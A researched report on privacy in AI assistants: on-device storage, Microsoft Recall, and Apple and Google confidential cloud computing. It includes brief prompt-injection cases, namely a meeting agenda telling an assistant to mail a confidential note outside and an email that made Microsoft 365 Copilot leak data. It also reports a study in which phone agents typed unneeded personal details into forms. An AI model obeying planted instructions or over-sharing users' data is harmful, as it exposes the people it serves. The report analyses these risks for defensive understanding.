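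Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running an AI assistant on the device determines where the computing happens, but not which apps the assistant reads, how long it keeps its notes, what it does in the owner's name or what the next update will change. Chung and Badhe both work for Google. They based their analysis on what Apple, Google and Microsoft have published about their systems, and did not test the systems.

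### What staying on the phone prevents

Suppose the assistant on the woman's phone reads her clinic's app and stores a note of the appointment only on the phone. The company that makes the assistant has no copy, so it can't sell the note, train a model on it, lose it in a data breach, hand it to the police or analyse it in five years with better software.

On-device processing protects best against anyone who wants data about many people at once. A hacker who breaks into a company's servers could copy records about ten million customers, but would have to break into ten million phones to collect the same records if they were stored only on phones. Investigators could order a company that holds such records to list everyone who opened a certain clinic's app last month. If the records are only on phones, investigators have to suspect someone first and then get that person's phone.

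Several of the cases described earlier depended on data being copied to a server. Stardust couldn't have passed its users' symptoms to an analytics company if it had kept them on their phones, and nobody at Air Canada could have looked up passwords in screenshots if the screenshots hadn't been collected in a database.

But local processing covers only the software that uses it. The replay tool in the clinic's app would still upload the same appointment screen. When a request is too large for the phone, many assistants also send it to a server, so the promise of local processing may apply to only part of what they do.

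### Who can still get at the data?

| Who wants the data | What changes if it stays on the phone | What protects it then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who breaks into the company's servers | There is nothing to find | Nothing more is needed |
| A malicious app | One store may now hold data from many apps | Isolation between apps, and care with permissions |
| A thief | Little, except that an unlocked phone holds more | Encryption and a strong passcode |
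| A partner who knows the passcode | The partner may find things she closed or deleted | Short retention, or a separate lock |
| Police with extraction tools | They need the phone, where a demand to the company might have been enough | Encryption, and whether the phone was recently unlocked |
| The phone's maker, through an update | It has no copy, but could change the software to make one | Public checks on updates, and the law |

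A partner who knows the passcode has the most to gain from a local record. The partner can already read whatever is still in the victim's apps, but the record might also show messages she has deleted, pages she has closed and how long she spent on each. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers point out that abusers often install spying software on family phones. Changing passwords helps victims little if the abuser knows the answers to their security questions. An abuser would not need to install anything if an assistant already kept a searchable history.

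Chung and Badhe add people whose employer manages their device, since the employer's administrators may be able to capture or review what is on it. They also mention journalists, doctors and lawyers, who might have to open a local record full of other people's secrets.

An intruder wouldn't need long with a phone to learn what its owner had been doing, judging by similar software for desktop computers. Iyamu's desktop software condensed a day's record to about one eighty-sixth of its size in 68 milliseconds, so that an AI agent could answer questions about it. Another desktop system, Yin, Wen and colleagues' *FOCAL* (2026), sorts a person's computer activity by task and summarises each task. In tests on 420 sessions assembled from existing screenshots, its summaries contained 61% of the key information, compared with 38% for a simpler method. Yin and colleagues want all of this to run on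 the device because screenshots can expose emails, chats, drafts and login details. That keeps the material off a server, but anyone who gets into the computer can find the day's activity already sorted and summarised.

### How phones protect what they store

Phones encrypt their storage with keys that depend on the owner's passcode and on a chip inside the phone. A thief who takes the storage out of a locked phone can't read it, and the chip slows down anyone who tries to guess the passcode. If a police tool got round the delays and could try ten codes a second, it would try every four-digit code in 17 minutes and every six-digit code in about 28 hours. Guessing a passcode of eight random lower-case letters and digits would take up to 9,000 years.

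Encryption protects much less once the owner has unlocked the phone after switching it on, because the phone then keeps many of the encryption keys in memory until it restarts. Extraction tools can usually copy far more data from a phone in that state. Apple and Google have therefore added automatic restarts for phones that stay locked for about three days.

Phones also keep each app's files away from other apps. Abelson and colleagues call this one of the main reasons phones are more secure than laptops, and they consider the iPhone's protections more thorough than Android's. This isolation holds unless the operating system has a serious flaw or the owner gives an app a way round it, such as permission to run as an accessibility service. An assistant is also a way round it, because it's meant to draw on many apps. A malicious app that can't read the owner's messages might trick the assistant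 into fetching them.

Android addresses this problem with the Private Compute Core, an isolated part of the operating system introduced in Android 12. According to *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Google employees, it can take in screen text, screenshots, notifications, contacts, app launches, location, microphone audio and camera images. On Pixel phones, the main package of features inside it could also read text messages and the call log.

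Android imposes two restrictions in return for this access. The features have no permission to use the internet, and they can communicate directly only with a short list of other programs. If they need something from a server, they have to go through a separate program, which can do only three things:

- take part in federated learning and similar statistics across many phones
- look something up in an online database without the server finding out what it was
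- download AI models that Google has specified in advance

Google has published the core of this program's code, so outsiders can check how data leaves the Private Compute Core, though they can't read the features' own code. An app can also keep its screens out of the Private Compute Core by blocking screenshots, as Signal does.

Android enforces both restrictions, so an attacker who took over the operating system could lift them. Marchiori and colleagues write that conclusions drawn from the data may also leave the isolated area in some cases, under rules that the system enforces. Suggestions have to appear on the screen, where an accessibility service could read them.

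Protected virtual machines are meant to keep data safe even if Android itself is attacked. A virtual machine is a separate computer simulated in software, and a protected one has memory that the rest of the phone, including Android, can't read. This protection holds if the small program that separates the virtual machine from Android has no serious flaw and the phone started up with genuine software. Google says it uses "Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute, or protected KVM" to guard the data behind Magic Cue. Private AI Compute is a cloud system, and protected KVM is Google's technology for protected virtual machines. Because Google says "or", people can't tell which of the three protects a particular message.

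None of this stops a partner with the passcode, but short retention does limit what the partner finds. At the rate of Iyamu's recorder, a phone that kept snapshots for five weeks would hold about 87,500, and one that erased them daily would hold 2,500. The phone also has to erase everything made from the snapshots. Chung and Badhe explain that a single meeting note can leave behind a summary, an entry in a search index, an inferred fact about a colleague, a temporary copy and lines in a log. Short retention also makes the assistant less useful, because it can't find last month's recipe if everything is erased overnight.

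All of these protections come from the phone's maker, which can change them with an update. Chung and Badhe assume that the maker may be careless but isn't trying to steal everything, because a maker that was could simply send out software to do it. Abelson and colleagues describe how French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a chat app used by drug dealers, by getting its update server to send out an altered version. Google says that key parts of its AI security software are "binary transparent", meaning outsiders can check released versions against a public record. This would expose a special version sent to one person, but not a worse version sent to everyone, unless somebody examined it and noticed the change.

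### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft's Recall runs on PCs, not phones, but it's the best-documented case of a company storing a long record of people's screens only on their own devices. According to Brinkmann's *TotalRecall* (2024), the version Microsoft first planned was on by default, took a snapshot every five seconds and stored it on the PC.

In June 2024 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that Recall's snapshot database was unencrypted, and released a program that copied it. In a test reported by Cyber Security News, Recall had captured 133 windows and 36 images, and the program found the word "password" 22 times in the text it extracted from them. Those matches weren't necessarily passwords, but they would show a thief where to look. The security company CyberCX tested Recall as a source of forensic evidence, and the police could have used it in the same way.

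Microsoft put the release on hold. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a new design that September.

| | First version | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | On by default | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Stored snapshots | Unencrypted | Encrypted, with keys tied to a security chip and the user's sign-in |
| Software that decrypts snapshots | No special protection | Runs in an enclave, an isolated part of memory closed even to administrators |
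| Looking at the history | No extra check | Face or fingerprint check, which expires after a time |
| Passwords and card numbers | No filter | Filter on by default, which reduces how many Recall stores |

People can also remove Recall from the PC, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft had its own staff and an outside company try to break into the new version. However, once someone has set Recall up, it accepts a PIN in case the fingerprint reader or camera breaks, so a partner who knows the PIN may be able to open the history.

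Microsoft released the new version in April 2025. The same month, the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable" security, legality and privacy problems, and urged the university's administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire (2026).

In March 2026 Hagenah reported a new weakness in Recall to Microsoft. He thought the encryption was sound, so he attacked the program that displays the timeline of snapshots, which runs outside the enclave and has to receive the snapshots in readable form. Any other program running under the same user's account can insert code into it without administrator rights, and copy the screenshots and text once the user has signed in. He could also extract some screenshots and metadata without any sign-in, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

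Microsoft closed the case on April 3, saying Recall was working as designed. It pointed to the time limit on each sign-in, but Hagenah says his tool can get round that by repeatedly querying the database, TechSpot reports.

Microsoft has a point, since it had described the display program as untrusted in its 2024 document, and malicious software running under someone's account could take its own screenshots anyway. But those screenshots would show only what happened after the software arrived, while Recall also gives it access to everything saved in the months before. Microsoft also wrote in that document that the time limit would restrict malware that tried to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, as Hagenah's tool does.

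This attack would be harder on a phone, because an ordinary app can't insert code into another app. But any stored history has to be readable when its owner looks at it, so someone holding the unlocked phone, or an accessibility service running on it, could read it then.

In April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, says that Microsoft apparently plans to roll it out further after making some changes. OpenAI now offers a similar record of people's activity on Macs, called Computer History, in ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*.

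Microsoft is also testing Project Pantheon, a more cautious app that stores only what the user chooses to save (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). An intruder would find much less in it, but people often want to look up something they didn't think to save.

### What the assistant gives away when it acts

If the woman asks a phone agent to book an appointment, the agent has to give the clinic her name and phone number. It might also share information the clinic doesn't need. Running the AI model on her phone wouldn't prevent this, because the clinic still receives whatever the agent types.

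*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers built ten imitation apps, modelled on services such as booking doctors, ordering food and renewing driving licences. The apps recorded everything the agent typed into a form, even if it never submitted the form. All 300 tasks were ordinary requests with no attacker involved. The agent could use some details freely, such as the person's name, but had to ask before using others, such as an ID number. A simulated user always said yes, so any restraint had to come from the agent.

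The apps contained three kinds of temptation:

- **Asking for too much.** An optional box for an insurance number came right after a required box for the name of the insurer. A careful agent wouldn't ask to use the number.
- **Giving details twice.** A box labelled "Priority Scheduling" asked again for a phone number that the person had already given. The booking didn't need it.
- **Filling every box.** An optional box for a date of birth sat between two required ones. A careful agent would leave it empty.

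Each run got a privacy score from 0 to 100%, averaged over the temptations the agent reached. The researchers counted how often an agent finished the task with a score of at least 70%. The last column of the table shows that figure divided by the share of tasks the agent finished.

| Model | Finished the task | Finished it and scored at least 70% for privacy | Share of finished tasks that reached 70% |
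|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% | 69% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% | 44% |

Even Kimi K2.5, the most careful of the five models, fell below the privacy threshold in almost a third of the tasks it finished. All five did worst at leaving optional boxes empty. These failures involved no trick or misunderstanding about permission, and the researchers attributed them to a tendency to fill in every available box. In the food delivery app, the agents typed contact details into about 60% of the boxes that repeated an earlier request for them.

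The researchers chose the 70% threshold, and a different one changes the order of the models. They also designed the apps to tempt the models, so the rates in real apps could be lower. Newer models would probably finish more of the tasks, but that alone wouldn't make them more careful with personal data. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the most tasks but came fourth on the average privacy score, partly because it got further into the forms and reached more boxes to fill in.

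An agent could show its user the completed form, with the optional answers marked, before sending it. Google has designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before it buys anything, but that rule doesn't cover typing a date of birth into a booking form.

Other people can also try to steer an agent. In an example from Chung and Badhe, a meeting agenda contains an instruction to send a confidential note to an outside address. An assistant that followed instructions it found in documents would send the note, even if it did all its processing on the phone. An attacker only has to get the assistant to read some text, which can be as easy as sending a message. Google says it is building new safeguards against this into Android.

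### Backups and diagnostics

Local data also leaves the phone in backups. Pixel phones, for example, copy a record of app use to their owners' Google Accounts. If the company holds the key to a backup, it has the server copy that local processing was meant to avoid, and the police can demand it. If only the owner has the key, the police would have to get the key from the owner. A backup can also outlast the original, so a note the woman deletes today may survive in last week's copy.

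Now Playing, the Pixel feature that names songs playing nearby, recognises the music on the phone. If the owner has agreed to share diagnostics, which are reports on how well the software works, Google also collects figures such as how often the feature succeeds. Google learns almost nothing about anyone from these figures. Marchiori and colleagues say that Google treats data about how the system is running as non-identifying if it meets k-anonymity, the rule that each record must match several others. The rule works well enough for a single percentage but gets harder to meet as reports grow more detailed.

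Microsoft says that Recall doesn't share snapshots with Microsoft or anyone else, but that Windows may send some diagnostic data, depending on the user's settings. Chung and Badhe found that Microsoft's documentation describes other ways for data to leave the device. Recall can request information about web pages from the internet, users can attach screenshots when they send feedback, and people in Europe can export their snapshots. Chung and Badhe couldn't tell from the documentation whether Recall notifies users when it makes the web requests. They also couldn't confirm that Apple's and Google's systems always notify users when an assistant uses a tool or passes on a request.

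### Conclusions drawn on the phone

Software can read everything on the phone and send out only what it concludes. Suppose an assistant works out from the woman's screens that she is pregnant, and sends the word "pregnant" to an advertising company along with her phone's advertising code. The company now has the fact she would most have wanted to keep private, even though no screenshot, message or list of apps has left the phone and the assistant's maker could truthfully say that all the processing happened there.

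The fullest debate about this kind of system has been over client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks photos or messages for forbidden material and reports what it finds. In August 2021 Apple announced a version for photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compare a short fingerprint of each photo with fingerprints of known images of child abuse. Apple delayed the launch after researchers published ways to defeat the fingerprint matching, and later abandoned the plan.

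Supporters argue that scanning on the phone lets the police find serious crimes while messages stay encrypted and nobody reads innocent ones. Apple's design was also limited to known illegal images, and people could avoid it by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

Abelson and colleagues replied that the search was narrow by choice, and that a government or company could change that choice. Adding other pictures to the list would make phones search for those too, and a software update could extend the search to text. Phone owners couldn't check what was on the list, since it would be illegal to show them the images. There was already pressure to widen the search, because EU governments had named terrorism and organised crime as targets alongside child abuse.

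China had already tried something similar. From 2009 it required new PCs to include Green Dam, which the authorities described as a pornography filter. It also looked for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A flaw in the software let any website the user visited take control of the PC.

Scanning for words would also catch many innocent people. Europol, the EU's police agency, has searched messages for about 5,000 words related to drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expect that scanning everyone's phone for the same words would get many hunters, gun collectors and novelists reported.

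Abelson and colleagues distinguish client-side scanning from antivirus software. Both search files on the device, but antivirus software works for the device's owner, while client-side scanning works against them. An assistant that finds a flight number for its owner is like antivirus software in this respect, so their argument doesn't show that such assistants are surveillance tools.

Apple's scanner could only have matched photos against a list, while a modern assistant can read text and pictures and answer questions about them. Its maker could turn it into a scanner just by giving it a new question and somewhere to send the answer. Android's Private Compute Core uses published code to limit where answers can go, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise. Google could still change that code, and nothing technical would stop a government from requiring it to.

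A researcher monitoring a phone's internet traffic would probably notice if it uploaded thousands of screenshots, but one encrypted word would be far harder to spot among everything else a phone sends in a day.

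## What changes when an assistant sends data to the cloud?

Assistants use servers mainly because the most capable AI models are too large for a phone. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, the largest model behind Siri AI reportedly has about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. At one byte each, they would take up 1,200 gigabytes, 100 times the working memory of a phone with 12 gigabytes. Smaller models on the phone handle easier jobs, such as deciding which notifications are urgent.

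The privacy of a request sent to the cloud depends on the kind of server that receives it. On an ordinary server, the company can read the request and keep a copy. Confidential computing is meant to prevent both by isolating the request from the company that runs the server. Google uses both kinds of server, so two features on the same phone can give the same message different levels of protection.

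### Where does a request go?

Siri AI can process a request on the phone, on Apple's own servers, or on servers in Google's data centres. Apple aims to use the most private option that can handle the request, 9to5Mac reports.

Deciding how to answer a request can itself involve a server. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a request to Siri AI may go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's confidential computing system, which then works out whether the phone can answer it or whether it needs the web or information from apps. If the woman in the earlier example asks when her appointment is, her question may go to a server first even though the answer is on her phone.

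Some questions go outside Private Cloud Compute. When Siri needs to search for something, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve its products unless the user turns off the Help Apple Improve Search setting. Asking Siri which clinics treat a certain condition could therefore leave a record with Apple, but asking it to summarise a message from the clinic shouldn't.

Users can find out where their requests went, but only when it is too late to stop them. An iPhone can keep a report of the requests it has sent to Private Cloud Compute, but the owner has to turn this on in the privacy settings and then export a file to read it. Google's Pixel phones list requests to the equivalent Google system in a network log.

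### What Google and Apple keep

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers most of what people ask Gemini, including questions about a screen. When the Keep activity setting is on, Google saves conversations, uploads and shared screens to the user's account and can use them to train its AI models. It deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

Human reviewers read some of these chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but a chat can still identify someone. If the woman had asked Gemini about her appointment screen, the picture might have included her name.

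If Keep activity is on, reviewers also see screenshots that Gemini takes while it operates apps. These can show anything visible in the app, and Google advises people not to let Gemini operate apps for tasks that involve sensitive information. Google uses transcripts from Gemini Live, the assistant's voice and video mode, to improve its services, but it uses the audio, video and shared screens for this only if the user agrees.

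When the Keep activity setting is off, Google stores chats for 72 hours and doesn't train models on them. It can still use them, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. People could easily trigger an exception by accident, because sending feedback on an answer may also send the last 24 hours of their chats. Google can then review those chats and keep them for up to three years.

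Turning the setting off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace, and stops it from carrying out tasks in a remote browser. People who want Gemini to work with their email therefore can't have a short retention period, although they have the most to gain from one.

Apple doesn't store the audio of Siri requests unless the user opts in. It does store some data about each request, such as its category, whether it succeeded and, if the user lets Siri use their location, roughly where the phone was. It can keep this data for up to two years under a random code that changes several times an hour, which would make it hard to assemble one person's history.

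People who opt in share much more. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, Apple may then store everything they say to Siri and all of Siri's replies. Only Apple's employees may listen to the recordings, but reviewers may also see related details, such as contacts' names.

| | Gemini, Keep activity on | Gemini, Keep activity off | Siri AI, no opt-in | Siri, opted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
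| How long the company keeps conversations | 18 months by default | 72 hours | Not kept, apart from search queries | Up to two years |
| How long it keeps reviewed ones | Up to three years | Up to three years, after feedback | None to review | More than two years, with no stated limit |
| Whose name is on them | The user's account, until outside review | The user's account | None | None, only a changing code |

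These terms also determine what a court or the police can obtain. Google's notice lists government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. Depending on one setting, Google might hold 18 months of a person's chats or three days of them. Apple should have no Private Cloud Compute conversations to hand over.

Gemini's 72-hour limit is also a different kind of protection from Apple's. The EFF noted that Google's promise not to review or learn from such messages appeared to be an internal policy, with no technical barrier to Google reading them. Confidential computing is an attempt to create one.

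### How Private Cloud Compute works

A request to Private Cloud Compute goes through roughly these steps:

1. The phone picks out the information that the model needs for the task.
2. The server sends the phone an attestation, which is a signed proof from its hardware of which software it is running. The proof includes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software at all.
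3. The phone compares the fingerprint with a public log of the versions Apple has approved. It won't send anything to a server running a version that isn't there.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only a server that has passed this check can read it.
5. The server decrypts the request and runs the model. Apple's staff have no administrator tools that would let them look inside while this happens.
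6. The server encrypts the answer, sends it back and keeps neither the request nor the answer.

Ordinary cloud services have no such public log. Converge Digest reports that every server presents its proof to users' devices, so the check happens on the phone for each connection instead of once a year in an auditor's report.

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless. A program that copied every request to a hidden folder could still have a valid fingerprint. Apple therefore publishes the software, supplies tools for examining it and pays people who find flaws. It publishes machine code, which is harder to read than the source code programmers write, but researchers can test what it does.

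Apple also designs the system so that nobody can steer one person's requests to a particular machine. An attacker who broke into one server would get whatever requests happened to arrive there, so the attack would be of little use to a stalker or an intelligence agency interested in one person.

Apple still learns each request's approximate size, which feature made it and how long it took. It says it doesn't link these details to the user's account.

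### Apple's software in Google's data centres

Until 2026, Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the machines for Private Cloud Compute. In June of that year, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding requests would go to Google Cloud servers with Nvidia AI chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. Apple's own servers still run alongside them, according to InfoQ (2026).

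Apple still controls the software, and iPhones trust only versions that Apple has approved. 9to5Mac reports that Apple's agreement with Google also forbids Google to train its models on Apple customers' requests. But people now depend on the isolation in Intel's and Nvidia's chips, and Google's staff maintain the machines.

Apple has added protections because of this. It keeps a permanent, checkable record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, so that nobody can secretly add one. For parts that could leak data if someone tampered with them, proof of which software is running must come from hardware made by at least two independent companies. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and that researchers must be able to inspect everything from the basic software on the chips upwards.

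When two vendors back a proof, one dishonest vendor can't fake it alone. That is arguably better than Apple's original arrangement, where one company vouched for everything. But a second vendor doesn't strengthen isolation in the same way, because a serious flaw in one company's chip might expose the data that chip is processing, however honest the others are. On balance, the new arrangement probably protects data somewhat less well than Apple's own servers, mainly because another company physically holds the machines.

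Outsiders had little information about the new system at first. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and planned an updated security guide for later in 2026. InfoQ reports that Apple hasn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses, so users don't know which countries' authorities could gain access to the machines. In June, Scientific American judged that people would largely have to trust Apple's claims until researchers could inspect the new system as they can the old one.

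### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips for features such as Magic Cue. A request first passes through relays run by other companies, which hide the phone's internet address, according to The Hacker News (2025). Isolated servers then pass the request to the AI chips, and another server checks the answer against Google's policies before it reaches the phone.

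*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of Private AI Compute that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the audit, including 15 writing the public summary. They examined the overall design and several components, but not the phone apps that use the system or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers.

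An iPhone checks a server's attestation itself, by comparing it with the public log. At the time of the audit, a phone using Google's system relied on Google to check the attestation. The phone encrypted its request with a key that came with its software, and a Google key store held the other half of that key. The key store decrypted requests only for servers that had permission from Borg Prime, the program that manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime gave that permission after checking the server's attestation.

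The auditors thought this worked well against a rogue employee, because no single person can tamper with Borg Prime, the key store or the AI chips. They concluded that user data was well protected from outsiders unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides otherwise. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent a copy of everything elsewhere. Only the hidden internet addresses would then protect a particular person from being targeted.

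Anderson and colleagues think a company that designs the chips can always build in a way to extract data, because the chips need the data in readable form to process it. In theory, a server could compute on data that stays encrypted, or several companies could each process a fragment that is meaningless on its own, but both methods are many times too slow for modern AI.

The audit's most important privacy finding was a weakness in the relays that could, under particular conditions, let an attacker work out who had sent a request by comparing the timing of traffic. The auditors rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that matching a request to a person would be difficult because so many people use the system at once.

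| | Apple's own servers | Apple's software on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| Who runs the machines | Apple | Google | Google |
| Whose chips do the work | Apple's | Nvidia's and Intel's | Google's, with AMD technology for some steps |
| Who checks the attestation | The phone | The phone | Google's own systems, as of the 2025 audit |
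| What outsiders can examine | The published software | The same, once Apple has released it | Published fingerprints and the audit summary |

Google publishes fingerprints of the software on its servers before using it, but they are much less useful without the software itself. Google promised to let experts inspect attestations and more of the software in later releases. Its technical brief on the system calls the audit a foundational step.

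### Attacks on the hardware

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's processor and its memory and watches or alters the data passing between them. The equipment costs at most about $1,000. TEE.fail worked against recent Intel and AMD processors and could forge attestations, so that an unprotected machine could pass for a protected one.

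All three attacks need physical access to a server, so nobody can carry them out over the internet. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist physical tampering. That is a fair description, but data centre staff have physical access, and the reason for using confidential computing is to keep the operator out.

An attacker targeting one of Apple's or Google's data centres would still have to get past the guards and fit the device unnoticed. Apple's record of approved machines should also make it harder to pass off a machine elsewhere as part of the system. And because requests aren't meant to be steerable to a particular machine, the attacker would collect strangers' data and not a chosen person's. A government that could order the operator to cooperate would face fewer of these obstacles.

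Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues also found a weakness in a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection, and exploiting it needs no device. The phone or computer checks a genuine server, but an attacker can silently divert the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

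Neither protected servers nor on-device processing can stop an assistant from following instructions hidden in what it reads. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. When the recipient later asked about something unrelated, Copilot followed the instructions and leaked data through an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

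### Who can check the proof?

Hardly any phone owners could check an attestation themselves. The phone does it for them, but Apple also makes the phone, so a user who suspects Apple still has to rely on Apple's software for the check. In practice, the protection comes from researchers who examine the software on both the phone and the server and would tell the public if either did something it shouldn't.

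Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing it at least lets others test a company's claims. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that public logs also allow checks after the fact. If a server keeps its attestations, an auditor can work out months later which software handled requests on a given day. A company that cheated would leave evidence, which is a strong deterrent if somebody checks.

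Miller also describes a recent case that should make people wary of the label "private". The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to many AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to such providers, then cut off three providers, apparently including Phala, which processes requests only on confidential computing hardware. This doesn't prove that the hardware failed, since a secret could leak before it reaches the protected area or after it leaves, but the customer's secret is exposed either way.

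### The company can change the terms

Even a system that works perfectly enforces only the rules its operator has chosen. Apple could approve new server software that keeps requests for a week, and every phone would accept it. Researchers would probably notice, because the software would have to appear in the public log, and the discovery would hurt Apple. But users would still have to accept the change or stop using the feature.

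Companies revise their terms. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, from iOS 27, Apple asks people to let it train on their data because it needs customer data to make Siri AI work well. This is far from breaking a promise, since Apple asks first, but the pressure to collect more will remain because it comes from the product itself.

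The blog Cryptography Engineering also considers what would happen if the UK ordered Apple to weaken its encryption for everyone. Such orders are secret, so Apple would in effect have to mislead its customers. Public logs would make a secret change to the servers hard to hide from anyone comparing versions. But an order to change the phone's software, so that it sent a second copy of the data elsewhere, would bypass the servers' protections entirely.

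### The conflict with encrypted messaging

People who use Signal or WhatsApp expect that only the participants can read a conversation. Starting from this expectation, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argues that confidential computing doesn't resolve the conflict between secure messaging and AI. Confidential computing uses isolated areas on servers called trusted execution environments (TEEs).

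With end-to-end encryption, the company in the middle never has the key, so its honesty and its hardware hardly matter. But when an assistant sends a message to a protected server, the server must decrypt it, so the message is safe only if the chips have no serious flaw, the published software does what researchers think it does, and nobody has tampered with the machine. Whittaker's objection also applies, since the provider still sets the rules.

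The companies reasonably answer that the message is already readable on the recipient's phone, and that a server that deletes it within seconds adds far less risk than one that stores it for 18 months. Someone who is going to use a cloud assistant anyway is much better off with Private Cloud Compute than with an ordinary server. But this doesn't help the sister in the earlier example, who chose an encrypted app so that she wouldn't have to assess anyone's servers. The EFF wants assistants built into the operating system to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, which would at least leave the decision to the phone's owner.

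The difference between the two kinds of server also matters for replies. Google tells users that it doesn't end-to-end encrypt the messages they create and send with the Gemini app. If the woman dictates a WhatsApp reply to Gemini, WhatsApp encrypts it on its way to her sister, but Google has already processed the words and can keep them for as long as her Gemini settings allow.
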